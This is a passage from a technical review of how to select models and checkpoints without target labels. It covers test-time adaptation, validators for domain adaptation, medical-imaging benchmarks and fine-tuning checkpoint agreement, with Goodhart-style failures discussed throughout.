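Each score fails for the method that trained on it but works for the other. Entropy fails for TENT, but it picks an AdaContrast configuration with 63.69% accuracy on CIFAR100-C, less than a point below the best, and on ImageNet-C it picks the best one. Consistency picks a TENT configuration with 59.56% accuracy on CIFAR100-C, though it fails for AdaContrast.

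Cygert and colleagues derive two selection rules from this. Their objective rule (OBJ) selects a model by the quantity that the method optimised in training. Their category rule (CAT) uses a different kind of score: consistency for TENT, SAR and EATA, and neighbourhood density for AdaContrast, RMT and MEMO. Averaged over the six methods in the table, regret is about 22 points under OBJ and about 2 under CAT.

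The likely mechanism is that training lowers the entropy of every TENT configuration, and lowers it most where the steps are largest. Ranking the configurations by entropy is therefore nearly the same as ranking them by step size. In Cygert and colleagues' plots for EATA, accuracy rises as entropy falls, until entropy drops below a threshold and accuracy starts to fall. This change of regime defines extremal Goodhart, and here training itself moves configurations past the threshold.

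Consistency works for TENT, which is a little surprising because a model that gives the same answer to everything is perfectly consistent. Perhaps the collapsed TENT models still switched confidently between a few wrong classes, which would give them low entropy but make their predictions change when the image is altered. Cygert and colleagues do not test this explanation, and they note that good and degenerate configurations differ only slightly in consistency.

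The CAT rule also deserves some suspicion because the methods were grouped after true labels had shown which scores did well for which methods. The 2 points of regret are thus the result of a selection, and the rule might do worse on a new set of methods. It already does badly in some cases. For SAR on CIFAR100-C, selecting by consistency gives 48.75% accuracy, while the oracle gives 60.01% and the median configuration 57.03%. For EATA on ImageNet-C, consistency gives 23.39% against the oracle's 35.98%. The standard deviation across the three repeats is 16.54 points in that case, about what two good runs and one total collapse would produce, so none of the three may have been close to the 23% average.

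### A large loss from a small search

The pools are far too small for ordinary winner's curse to explain these failures. In the normal example, choosing the best-scoring of ten configurations lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, while TENT loses 55 points on CIFAR100-C with eight configurations. If luck in the sample were the cause, the results would also vary between repeats, but the 5.32% has a standard deviation of only 0.05.

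Larger pools don't do consistently worse either. EATA and SAR have 16 configurations to TENT's eight, and entropy selection reduces accuracy more for EATA than for TENT, but less for SAR. The clearest difference between success and failure is whether the selector overlaps with the training objective. TENT and AdaContrast each have eight configurations from the same grid of learning rates and momentum, and swapping the selector reverses which of the two fails.

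When adaptation and model selection use the same quantity, the number of configurations understates how much searching has been done. TENT takes thousands of small steps to lower entropy in each configuration, and the developer then selects among eight configurations by entropy again. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this is closer to a causal Goodhart effect than to a regressional one, because an intervention on the model has changed what its score means. The results of Cygert and colleagues show that selection can fail disastrously without a large search. They did not vary the size of the pool while holding the rest fixed, so their results do not show how much worse a larger search would be.

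Overlap between the selection metric and the training objective isn't enough by itself to cause a large loss of accuracy. MEMO also minimises entropy, but selecting its configuration by entropy loses only 1.58 points on average. MEMO resets after every image, so errors can't accumulate and make a configuration collapse. Its median configuration is within 0.6 points of its best, so even a poor selector loses little accuracy. Cygert and colleagues classify MEMO as a consistency method, and selecting by consistency also loses little. However, MEMO is much slower than TENT, taking 22,474 seconds on CIFAR100-C compared with 481.

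Batch size can also change the regret within a single method. As TENT's batch size on CIFAR100-C rose from 10 to 32, 64 and 128, its accuracy under entropy selection rose from 5.32% to 25.94%, 57.94% and 66.10%. The oracle reached 67.59% at 128, so almost all of the regret had gone, even though entropy was still both the training objective and the selection criterion. Larger batches mean fewer updates and steadier estimates in the normalisation layers, which probably kept the aggressive configurations from collapsing. EATA still had a large regret at a batch size of 128, where entropy selection gave 44.53% and the oracle 68.22%.

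### Longer runs break selectors that had worked

Cygert and colleagues also repeated the test sequences of CIFAR100-C and ImageNet-R ten times, so that each model adapted for longer. On the normal CIFAR100-C sequence, TENT with the best settings from ImageNet-C reached 59.56% accuracy, close to the oracle's 60.16%. On the repeated sequence it reached 28.68%, while the oracle reached 60.36%. The median TENT configuration fell from 54.46% to 13.90%, which means at least half of the configurations collapsed on the longer sequence.

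The category rule also did worse on the longer sequences. Neighbourhood density had chosen an AdaContrast configuration within a third of a point of the best on ImageNet-R, but on the long version it chose one with 7.43% accuracy when another reached 36.81%. Selecting by consistency gave TENT 36.09% accuracy on the long CIFAR100-C sequence, and the spread again suggests that one run in three collapsed. Collapsed models may become more uniform the longer they run, which would make consistency less able to detect them, but this is a guess.

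Accuracy on labelled source pictures was the most reliable score for selection. Choosing by it never lost more than six points on the long sequences, and for TENT on CIFAR100-C it matched the oracle. A collapsed model also fails on the source pictures, so this score identifies collapsed models even where it misses the best configuration. It requires the developer to still have the source data, which some uses of test-time adaptation rule out for privacy reasons.

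Selection is also harder in a live system, because a developer has to choose a configuration before the end of the run, whereas the selectors in these experiments accumulate their scores over the whole run. For SAR on ImageNet-R, Cygert and colleagues tracked the configuration that selecting by consistency would have given after each batch. This was the best configuration very early on, then one whose accuracy steadily declined, and the best configuration again only from around batch 1,100.

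### What 100 labels buy

Selecting by accuracy on 100 randomly chosen test images comes within one point of the oracle in 20 of the 30 combinations of tuned method and dataset. The largest gap is 3.7 points, for EATA on ImageNet-C, where reusing another dataset's settings loses 21 points.

So few labels can be enough because the developer mainly needs to avoid keeping a collapsed model, and a 50-point gap in accuracy is obvious on 100 pictures. An accuracy near 60% measured on 100 pictures has a standard error of about 5 points, so the developer cannot reliably tell apart two configurations that differ by 2 points, but choosing the worse one lowers accuracy by only those 2 points.

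The 100 labels help more by avoiding very poor results than by winning often. Reused settings match or beat the 100 labels in 17 of the 30 combinations, and the 100 labels match or beat reused settings in 14. Cygert and colleagues' statement that a hundred labels consistently improve on unsupervised selection is therefore too strong if it covers reused settings. The statement is much more accurate for selection by entropy, which the 100 labels match or beat in 26 of the 30 combinations.

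The choice of selector also changes how the adaptation methods rank. Under oracle selection, EATA ranks second of seven and TENT sixth, but TENT beats EATA under four of the five selectors that use no target labels. EATA has more settings to tune, and oracle selection favors methods with more settings because using the true labels always identifies the good ones.

### Later evidence and newer selectors

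*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the earlier study, confirms that these methods collapse easily. With test sequences up to 20 times the usual length and batches of ten, TENT ended up performing worse than the unadapted model on all five benchmarks.

Sójka and colleagues changed how the candidate models adapt, but kept how the model is selected the same. In many adaptation methods, a "student" copy of the model trains on answers from a "teacher" copy, whose weights slowly follow the student's. The student's errors can therefore enter the teacher and return as training targets. To prevent this, they froze the teacher at its original weights. Across 40 combinations of method, benchmark and batch size, accuracy fell at least a percentage point below the unadapted model's in 21 with the usual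 teacher and in 3 with the frozen one. Freezing also made the learning rate matter less. At 50 times the default rate, AdaContrast's accuracy on long ImageNet-C was 12.4% with the usual teacher and 32.7% with the frozen one.

A pool with fewer collapsed configurations should be safer under any selector, though the frozen teacher can reduce accuracy where the original method was doing well. It lowered CoTTA's accuracy from 52.8% to 35.4% on long ImageNet-C. Sójka and colleagues still regard hyperparameter selection as an open problem. In one of their comparisons, a very slowly updating teacher beat the frozen one over 20 repetitions of the test sequence but fell well below it over 100, so a developer who compared them on the shorter run would have picked the wrong one for the longer.

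There is similar evidence from medical image segmentation. *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (2025) reports that entropy and consistency fluctuate so much under shift and noise that tuning by them gives unstable results across medical centres.

Agreement between models is a score that entropy minimisation does not directly optimise. Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, plotted how often pairs of adapted models agree on source pictures against how often they agree on target pictures. After a rescaling, the points fall on a straight line, and the models' source and target accuracies fall on nearly the same line. A developer can therefore fit the line to agreement, which needs no labels, and use it to estimate a configuration's target accuracy from its accuracy on labelled source pictures. Models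 adapted with different learning rates and batch sizes fall on the same line. On CIFAR10-C, this method picked configurations less than 1% from the best. It needs labelled source data, as selection by source accuracy does, and nobody has proved that the agreement and accuracy lines must coincide.

Another way to avoid overlap is to compute the score before adaptation. *MORPHEUS* uses the entropy and the internal geometry of the unadapted model's outputs to predict which adaptation method will do best, so adaptation can't have lowered the entropy in the score.

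In *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?*, Jhawar and Wang (2026) tested this approach on 675 simulated deployments of CIFAR-100-C. Each selector chose between four adaptation methods and no adaptation, after being trained with labels from some corruptions and then tested on another. Never adapting had a mean regret of 4.98 points. The selector *MORPHEUS* had a mean regret of 4.14 points when it used entropy alone and 1.17 when it used geometry. On DomainNet-126, the entropy version did worse than never adapting, with a regret of 4.89 points compared with 1.93.

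The remaining regret has a different source from TENT's. Jhawar and Wang built pairs of CIFAR-100-C deployments with the same pictures in a different order, and the best option differed in 157 of 270 pairs. A score that ignores order is the same for both deployments in a pair, so it must select the wrong option for one of them whenever they have no best option in common. They prove more generally that if two equally likely deployments produce the same evidence but have different best options, every selector is wrong at least half the time on average.

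They also built a selector that tracks how the unadapted model's outputs change over the stream, which cut the regret on CIFAR-100-C to 0.31. This advantage disappeared when they randomised the streams instead of designing them so that order mattered. *MORPHEUS* with geometry then had a regret of 0.21, compared with 0.34 for their selector.

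## A million checkpoints ranked without target labels

Unlike test-time adaptation, unsupervised domain adaptation trains on source and target data together, usually by minimising

$$L = L_{\text{cls}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{adapt}}$$

The first term is the classification error on source examples, and the second aligns the two domains. DANN, a common method, trains the classifier against a second network, which is trained to distinguish source from target pictures by their features, the internal numbers a network uses to represent an input. The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly training favors alignment.

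One training run produces many checkpoints, and every new value of $\lambda$ or the learning rate adds another run. A validator is the score used to rank these checkpoints. It may use source labels but not target labels.

The most obvious validator is accuracy on held-out source examples. But Saito, Kim and colleagues (2021) point out in *Tune it the Right Way* that a model can do very well on it by ignoring the target ($\lambda = 0$). Other validators therefore use the target data, but each can give a high score to a different kind of bad model.

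### From entropy to neighbourhood density

Saito and colleagues found a clear case where selecting by entropy led to a confidently wrong model. They trained DANN on OfficeHome, a set of pictures of everyday objects, with a target that contained only some of the source classes. DANN confidently matched target objects to the wrong source classes. Selecting by entropy gave a model with 35.1% accuracy, while selecting by their own score gave one with 70.8%. Entropy also did badly with MCC, a method that trains a model to confuse classes less. On one task, selecting by entropy gave a model with 53.8% accuracy, when the candidates ranged from 53.7% to 72.0%.

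Their score, soft neighbourhood density (SND), relies on an assumption about features. Target pictures that a source-trained model represents similarly probably belong to the same class, so good adaptation should keep these neighbours together and a bad alignment will split them up. To compute the score, let $f_i$ be the model's output probabilities for picture $i$, rescaled to length 1. The similarity of two pictures is the dot product $f_i \cdot f_j$, and a softmax turns each picture's similarities into a distribution over its neighbours:

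$$Q_{ij} = \frac{\exp(f_i \cdot f_j/\tau)}{\sum_{m \ne i}\exp(f_i \cdot f_m/\tau)}, \qquad \text{SND} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \ne i} Q_{ij}\log Q_{ij}$$

Saito and colleagues set the temperature $\tau$ to 0.05, which gives distant pictures almost no weight. High entropy is good here because it means a picture has many neighbours that are about equally close.

Suppose there are 1,000 target pictures in ten equally common classes. A perfect and fully confident model gives each picture 99 identical neighbours, so its SND is $\log 99 \approx 4.6$. A collapsed model, which gives every picture the same output, gives each one 999 identical neighbours, so its SND is $\log 999 \approx 6.9$. This is the highest possible value, so the collapsed model ranks above the perfect one.

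Saito and colleagues knew about this weakness. In a toy example, the score was 6.79 for points in six clusters and 7.49 for the same number of points in a single cluster. They advised developers to check that the model still fits the source data, and wrote that no metric they knew of detects this kind of collapse well.

### Asking for confidence and variety

Batch nuclear norm maximisation (BNM) began as a training method, and Musgrave and colleagues proposed using its objective as a validator. Put the predictions for all target pictures into a matrix $P$ with $N$ rows and $C$ columns, one column per class. The score is the nuclear norm of $P$, which is the sum of its singular values $\sigma_r$:

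$$\text{BNM} = \lVert P \rVert_* = \sum_r \sigma_r(P)$$

When every prediction is fully confident and $n_c$ pictures go to class $c$, the singular values are the square roots of the class counts, so the score is $\sum_c \sqrt{n_c}$. In the example with 1,000 pictures, a confident model that uses all ten classes equally scores 100, the collapsed model scores 31.6, and a model that gives every class a probability of 10% scores 10.

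BNM thus penalises collapse, but it favours even class counts whether or not the true classes are balanced. In a two-class task where 900 of 1,000 pictures belong to one class, a perfect model scores $\sqrt{900} + \sqrt{100} = 40$. A confident model that assigns 500 pictures to each class scores 44.7, although it can be at most 60% accurate.

Musgrave and colleagues also proposed ClassAMI, which clusters the features with a standard algorithm and measures how well the clusters match the predicted classes. It improves on the older silhouette score, which measures how well separated the clusters are without using the predictions.

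Entropy, SND, BNM and ClassAMI all stay the same if a model swaps the names of its classes. If a perfect model began giving every class the wrong name, calling cats dogs and dogs cats, for example, its accuracy would fall to zero but all four scores would be unchanged. Adapted models rarely go that far because they also train on source labels, but DANN's failure on OfficeHome was a partial version of this.

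### Reweighting the source errors

Deep embedded validation (DEV), from You, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, uses the source labels to estimate the error on the target. If a kind of picture is three times as common in the target as in the source, its source errors should count three times. With $p$ and $q$ for the source and target distributions and $\ell$ for the loss on one example,

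$$E_{p}\!\left[\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell(x)\right] = E_{q}\big[\ell(x)\big]$$

The developer doesn't know the ratio $q/p$ but can estimate it by training a classifier to tell source from target examples. If this classifier gives an example a probability $d$ of being from the target, the weight is $\frac{n_s}{n_t}\cdot\frac{d}{1-d}$, where $n_s$ and $n_t$ are the sizes of the two datasets.

The weights become enormous for pictures that are common in the target and almost absent from the source. You and colleagues therefore compute them on the model's features, which overlap more after adaptation. They also use the fact that the weights should average 1 to reduce the noise. With $\bar L$ for the average weighted loss and $\bar W$ for the average weight,

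$$\text{DEV} = \bar L + \eta\,(\bar W - 1), \qquad \eta = -\frac{\text{cov}(L, W)}{\text{var}(W)}$$

A low DEV value is good. The method assumes that inputs with the same features have the same class probabilities in both domains, and a bad alignment breaks this assumption. If a model gives target cats the same features as source dogs, the domain classifier can't separate them and the weights stay near 1. DEV is then close to the source loss, which is low even though the model misclassifies the cats.

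Musgrave and colleagues found a more practical problem with $\eta$, which can become huge when the weights hardly vary. Their normalised version, DEVN, divides the weights by the largest one and then shifts them so that they average exactly 1. The correction term then disappears and every weight lies between 0 and 2, so DEVN is probably close to an ordinary source loss.

### The benchmark

To compare these validators, Musgrave and colleagues trained models on 31 tasks with ten adaptation algorithms and 100 random hyperparameter settings for each, saving 20 checkpoints per run. The tasks were one with handwritten digits (MNIST to MNISTM), six from Office31, 12 from OfficeHome and 12 from DomainNet126. For the 19 tasks outside DomainNet126, they repeated the search with features from a second layer of the network, which brought the total to 1,000,000 checkpoints. They scored all of them with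 35 variants of eight validators, then used the true target labels to measure how well each variant ranked them.

Their weighted rank correlation gives checkpoint $i$ the weight

$$w_i = \max\!\left(\frac{R_S(i)}{\max R_S},\; \frac{R_A(i)}{\max R_A}\right)^{2}$$

where $R_S$ and $R_A$ are its ranks by score and by true accuracy, counted from the bottom. A checkpoint at the top of either ranking has a weight of 1, and one halfway up both has a weight of a quarter. The measure therefore penalises a validator both for ranking a bad model highly and for missing a good one.

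In an invented example, two validators both have an ordinary correlation of 91.6 out of 100. The one that gives high scores to some poor models has a weighted correlation of 67.0, and the other has 93.9.

### Which validators ranked checkpoints best

The table gives average weighted correlations across the checkpoints of all ten algorithms for one variant of each validator. The SND variant uses the settings that Saito and colleagues recommended.

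| Validator | Office31 and OfficeHome | DomainNet126 | MNIST to MNISTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy (held-out) | 86.7 | 75.5 | −4.3 |
| DEVN | 81.2 | 60.2 | −43.7 |
| ClassAMI (source and target) | 75.9 | 78.2 | −31.0 |
| BNM (target) | 57.0 | 82.6 | 54.7 |
| Entropy (target) | 44.4 | 64.8 | −38.5 |
| DEV | −3.0 | 28.7 | −30.6 |
| SND | −81.3 | −87.0 | −82.5 |

Plain source accuracy was the best validator on Office31 and OfficeHome, and BNM was best where source accuracy did less well. Leaving out the digits task, source accuracy was best for six of the ten algorithms, ClassAMI for three and BNM for one. Small details also mattered. ClassAMI's correlation on Office31 and OfficeHome is 75.9 when it clusters source and target features together but −21.3 when it clusters the target features alone, and a developer couldn't have discovered this without target labels.

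*Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* notes that popular training objectives can also serve as validators. Such a validator might fail on models trained with the same objective, as entropy did with TENT. BNM ranks BNM-trained models less well than it ranks the whole pool, with correlations of 43.2 against 57.0 on Office31 and OfficeHome and 67.2 against 82.6 on DomainNet126. The decline is mild, possibly because these models also train on source labels, which TENT does not use.

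Even with the best validator for each algorithm, the selected models were on average 1.7 to 6.3 points less accurate than those chosen by the oracle. The true gap is likely larger, because Musgrave and colleagues used target labels from the same tasks to identify the best validators.

### A high correlation and the wrong winner

On DomainNet126, source accuracy ranked most checkpoints sensibly but put the unadapted model first, which makes sense because that model was trained only on source images. For all six algorithms paired with source accuracy, the selected models matched the unadapted model to within 0.1 points on all 12 tasks, so the whole search would have gained the developer almost nothing. For DANN, the average regret was about 7 points.

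The weighted correlation does not reliably reveal this failure. For the BSP algorithm on DomainNet126, source accuracy has a weighted correlation of 96.1, yet selecting by source accuracy still picks the unadapted model. The regret is only about 2 points because BSP barely improves on that model. With hundreds of checkpoints near the top, ranking the wrong one first hardly affects the correlation, even when each has nearly full weight. Regret is the more direct measure for a developer who cares about which checkpoint is selected.

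Musgrave and colleagues prefer correlation because it is less sensitive to noise than the accuracy of the top few runs. This is a good reason to use correlation for ranking validators, but a developer who selects a single model depends on that model's accuracy.

The digits task shows how large the regret can be. With DANN, oracle selection gave 92.2%, but selecting by source accuracy gave the unadapted model, at 57.6%. With BNM, oracle selection gave 63.3%, while ClassAMI gave 24.8%, far below the unadapted model. Musgrave and colleagues left this task out when choosing the best validator for each algorithm. They treated it as an outlier, partly because it uses a much smaller network, but someone with a new task doesn't know whether it will be one too.

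### Why neighbourhood density came last

SND did much worse than chance in this benchmark, but it was the best score in the study that introduced it. Saito and colleagues reported that when source and target had the same classes, models selected by SND averaged 74.3% accuracy on Office31 and OfficeHome, compared with 71.9% for models selected by entropy and 75.5% for the best available models.

Both studies adapted models from photographs to clipart on DomainNet, using the same 126 classes and the same algorithm, CDAN. In Saito and colleagues' study, SND picked a model with 64.9% accuracy when the best model had 65.6%. In the benchmark, SND with the same settings has a weighted correlation of −84.0 on this task. So neither the dataset nor the algorithm explains the difference.

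The pools of candidates were very different, though. Saito and colleagues tried five values of $\lambda$ for CDAN, from 0.1 to 1.5, including the usual 1.0, and kept the other settings fixed. Musgrave and colleagues drew the learning rate at random between 0.00001 and 0.1, and the weight on the source classification loss between 0 and 1. Some of their models must have had a high learning rate and almost no source training, which violates the condition Saito and colleagues set for using SND. Such models can easily collapse, and SND then ranks them first.

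If this is right, it is a clear case of extremal Goodhart. Denser neighbourhoods indicate better models among reasonable configurations, but a wider search adds configurations where they indicate collapse. This explanation would also fit Cygert and colleagues' finding that SND worked for AdaContrast on ImageNet-R but failed on a longer test sequence.

This account is still an inference. The two studies also measured success differently, one by the accuracy of the selected model and the other by correlation. Recomputing SND's correlation on only the benchmark's checkpoints with good source accuracy would test the account directly, but Musgrave and colleagues do not report that correlation.

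### Medical images in 2026

Later benchmarks have added validators and kinds of data without finding a dependable validator. The most extensive recent one for medicine is *How Far from Clinical Deployment?* by Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026). They trained over 80,000 checkpoints with ten adaptation algorithms and applied 13 validators in 11 scenarios, such as moving from one hospital's brain scans to another's. They also used validators to choose between algorithms, whereas earlier benchmarks had mostly used them to choose among the checkpoints of a single algorithm.

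The checkpoints usually included a good model. The best one in each scenario had an average accuracy of 84.5%, compared with 87.5% for models trained on labelled target data. But no validator found these models consistently. Even when Xiong and colleagues used target labels to pick the best validator for each scenario, the selected model was on average 6.4 points worse than the oracle's, and 10.6 points worse in one case. In practice, a developer has to choose a validator beforehand. *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, by the same group, reports that DEVN had the smallest average gap of any single validator across seven of these scenarios, at 9.3 points. DEV and source loss came next, so the three best validators all used source labels.

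SND ranked higher this time. In the one scenario that Xiong and colleagues present in detail, it was among the eight best of the 13 validators and selected a model with 80.7% accuracy. Their pool had three values of $\lambda$, a fixed learning-rate schedule and full weight on the source loss, so it was closer to Saito and colleagues' pool than to the benchmark's. We would expect this result if SND failed earlier because of the pool.

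In the same scenario, combining the checkpoints of nine algorithms into one pool raised the oracle's accuracy from an average of 89.7% to 93.2%. The accuracy of the model selected by DEVN also rose, from an average of about 83% within single algorithms to 85.7%. But the accuracy of the model selected by the MCC objective, which can also serve as a validator, fell from about 84% to 80.4%. A possible reason, proposed in the seven-scenario study, is that a validator may favour algorithms trained on an objective like its own. The selected accuracies vary by up to 10 points between repeats, so a single scenario is weak evidence for this.

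Uneven classes may also matter, as we would expect from the BNM example. In one set of brain scans, 85 of 516 people had Alzheimer's disease. InfoMax, another validator that rewards confident and varied predictions, selected a model with 70.6% accuracy on these scans, while DEVN selected one with 84.6%. But InfoMax was the best of the leading validators on children's chest X-rays, where the classes are also uneven.

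Part of the gap to the oracle probably exists because the oracle's accuracy is overstated. In the detailed scenario, the target dataset has 391 brain scans, so each of the five validation sets has about 78. The oracle picks the best of 1,350 checkpoints using the same scans on which its accuracy is reported. An accuracy of 90% measured on 78 scans has a standard error of more than 3 points, so the winner's curse may inflate the oracle's accuracy by a few points. This could help explain why the oracle beats a model trained on labelled target data. It is less likely to explain the largest gap, 10.6 points, which occurred on a target dataset of 5,856 chest X-rays.

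## Choosing a fine-tuning checkpoint by agreement

Supervised fine-tuning adapts a pretrained language model to a task by training it on example prompts and responses. Each run saves a series of checkpoints, and the developer keeps one. These checkpoints are usually much closer in quality than the candidates in the image experiments. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) studied 75 such runs in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* and found a median gap of 3.5 points between a run's best and worst checkpoint, so at least half of the runs can't have contained a collapsed checkpoint.

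Their label-free rule is called checkpoint agreement. For each prompt, the developer finds the most common answer among the run's own checkpoints. With $a_t(x)$ for the answer of checkpoint $t$ and $T$ for the number of checkpoints, this reference answer is

$$r(x) = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\big[a_t(x) = a\big]$$

The developer then computes each checkpoint's agreement score $S_{\text{agr}}$ with this reference and keeps the checkpoint with the highest score. *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging* uses a closely related rule, but chooses among checkpoints from several algorithms.

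Here is an invented run with three checkpoints and four arithmetic prompts:

| Prompt | Correct answer | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| 3 | 30 | 28 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 5 | 9 | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| Agreement | | 75% | 100% | 50% | |
| Accuracy | | 50% | 75% | 75% | |

The rule selects the checkpoint from step 200. This choice has zero regret, but the checkpoint's score overstates its accuracy by 25 percentage points. On each of prompts 2 and 3, only one checkpoint is wrong, and the other two outvote it. On prompt 4, two checkpoints make the same mistake, so the checkpoint from step 300 loses a point for its correct answer. It therefore ranks last, although it is as accurate as the one selected.

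### The runs

Chang and colleagues fine-tuned models from the Qwen3, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral families, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Each training set had about 2,700 examples, either of mathematics or of commonsense questions. The 75 runs cover 24 set-ups (combinations of model, task and training settings), most with three random seeds. Each run has 10, 11 or 31 checkpoints.

The measurement of optimism uses all 75 runs, the main mathematical comparison uses 60 runs from 19 set-ups, and a later commonsense experiment uses 12 newly trained runs. The first two analyses share runs, so their results don't independently confirm each other.

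### Choosing on one half and measuring on both

To measure how far selection fits the items it uses, Chang and colleagues split the test items into two halves. They choose a checkpoint on one half, then use the true labels to compare its accuracy with the last checkpoint's on each half. With $G_{\text{in}}$ for the gain on the half used for selection and $G_{\text{out}}$ for the gain on the other half, the same-item optimism is

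$$B = G_{\text{in}} - G_{\text{out}}$$

They then swap the halves and average over 200 different splits of each run's items. Both halves are the same size (about 660 items for GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems), and the checkpoint is the same on both. If the choice of checkpoint did not depend on which items were in the selection half, $B$ would average zero.

*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) traces the general principle of keeping evaluation data out of the selection to Cawley and Talbot, and describes their work as best known for this advice.

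The table gives average gains over the last checkpoint, in points, with 95% intervals for the differences.

| Selection rule | Selection half | Other half | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint agreement | 0.28 | −0.03 | 0.31 (0.22 to 0.41) |
| Accuracy on true labels | 1.33 | 0.05 | 1.29 (1.01 to 1.59) |

Selecting by agreement uses no labels, but it still overfits to the prompts used to choose the checkpoint. A checkpoint that happens to get more of these prompts right will usually also match the most common answer on more of them, so some of the luck that raises its accuracy also raises its agreement. This overfitting is about a quarter as large as when selecting with labels, probably because agreement is only loosely correlated with that luck, while selecting by accuracy maximises it directly.

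The 0.28 points are a real gain in accuracy on the selection half. A developer who needed answers only to those prompts would benefit from it, though they could also use the most common answers. The gain is misleading only when used to predict accuracy on new prompts, where it disappears.

This same-item optimism is narrower than the optimism defined earlier, which is the winner's score minus its accuracy. Comparing the matched halves gives the difference between two accuracies, so it would not reveal the 25-point overstatement in the example above.

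Even with true labels, almost none of the gain carries over to the other half. On the full test set, the best checkpoint is on average 0.97 points more accurate than the last, but the winner's curse inflates this figure because the same items are used to pick the best checkpoint and to measure its accuracy. Keeping the last checkpoint therefore probably loses less than a point. Differences this small are hard to detect with 660 items, because the measured gap between two checkpoints has a standard error of about 1.2 points if they differ in correctness on one item in ten.

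### Better than validation loss, but perhaps not than the last checkpoint

In the main comparison, Chang and colleagues chose checkpoints on validation data and measured their accuracy on independent test items. They selected by agreement, by labelled accuracy, and by validation loss, which measures how improbable the reference responses are under the model. Validation loss therefore requires labels, whereas agreement requires only the prompts.

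The table gives the average advantage of agreement in points, with 95% intervals.

| Experiment | Runs | Over validation loss | Over the last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60 | 0.85 (0.36 to 1.40) | 0.15 (−0.08 to 0.37) |
| Commonsense | 12 | 1.08 (0.50 to 1.50) | 0.12 (−0.03 to 0.28) |
| GSM8K with more validation questions | 12 | 0.14 (−0.94 to 0.80) | 0.03 (−0.28 to 0.39) |

In mathematics, agreement clearly beats validation loss, mostly because validation loss does 0.70 points worse than keeping the last checkpoint. It is unclear whether agreement improves on the last checkpoint, because the interval includes zero. The same is true of labelled accuracy, which gains 0.01 points (−0.33 to 0.35). These intervals don't show that either rule is equivalent to keeping the last checkpoint, but they make an average gain of more than about 0.4 points from agreement unlikely.

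The commonsense experiment shows the same pattern and is the stronger evidence, because Chang and colleagues fixed its protocol before training and chose the checkpoints before looking at the test items. In the third experiment, which reuses 12 existing GSM8K runs with 1,024 validation questions, even the advantage of agreement over validation loss is unresolved.

In a comparison of 81 runs, checkpoints chosen by agreement beat the last checkpoint by 0.25 points on GSM8K (0.03 to 0.47), but the average gain was slightly negative on the other two task groups. Singling out the best of three subgroups risks the winner's curse again, and Chang and colleagues treat these figures as descriptive.

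Using more unlabelled prompts helps. In mathematics, with 32 prompts, the checkpoint chosen by agreement was 0.14 points worse than the last checkpoint, but with the full set of just over 300 it was 0.15 points better. We would expect this if part of the score's error is sampling noise.

With very few examples, agreement may be a better guide than true labels. In the commonsense experiment, selecting by labelled accuracy on 32 questions gave a checkpoint about 0.8 points worse than the last one, while selecting by agreement on 32 questions gave one only about 0.15 points worse. Each of the 32 questions is worth about 3 points of accuracy, so one or two lucky answers can decide the choice. Agreement probably varies less, which would fit Cawley and Talbot's point that low variance matters in a selection criterion.

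The training schedule may also explain why selection by agreement stays so close to the last checkpoint. Chang and colleagues reduced the learning rate steadily over each run, so the late checkpoints should differ little from one another. They would then tend to agree with one another, and the selected checkpoint would often be one of them. This makes agreement safe when training improves the model throughout, but if a long run got worse towards the end, agreement could select a bad late checkpoint.

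*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) found validation loss to be a misleading baseline for choosing checkpoints of models trained to act as agents. In 10 of 11 runs, the checkpoint after the first pass through the data had the lowest loss, but the best one always came from the third pass or later. Selecting by loss would have given task success 2.1 to 6.7 points lower than selecting the best checkpoint, with a median of 3.9. These figures are somewhat inflated because the same questions were used to identify the best checkpoint and to measure its lead.

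Some evidence also favours validation loss. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) found that among training runs sharing a model, dataset and recipe, lower loss went with higher judged quality, with rank correlations from −0.38 to −0.88. But a score that ranks runs well may still rank the checkpoints within one run badly. Their training data were also unusually clean, since every example had already passed the evaluation used to judge the models.

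### Uncertainty-guided selection

A method for reinforcement learning claims larger gains. In this kind of training, a model generates answers and learns from the rewards they receive. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, score a checkpoint by its recent rewards on the questions it was least sure about. They take the questions from the last 100 training steps, rank them by how improbable the model found its own answers, and keep the most uncertain $p$ per cent. With $W_p$ for these questions and $R_s$ for the average reward on question $s$, the score is

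$$\text{Score} = \frac{1}{|W_p|}\sum_{s \in W_p} R_s$$

The method is based on the idea that success on hard questions predicts a checkpoint's generalisation better than success on easy ones. The rewards and probabilities are already in the training log, so the method needs no validation set and almost no extra computation. But it is not label-free when the rewards come from labels, as they do for mathematics problems graded against a known answer.

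Nguyen and colleagues tested three models of about a billion parameters or fewer, with ten checkpoints per run and three seeds. They trained on three datasets and tested on four benchmarks, which gives 12 combinations of model and benchmark per training dataset. Their method was best, or tied for best, in 6, 9 and 5 of the 12 combinations for the three datasets, respectively.

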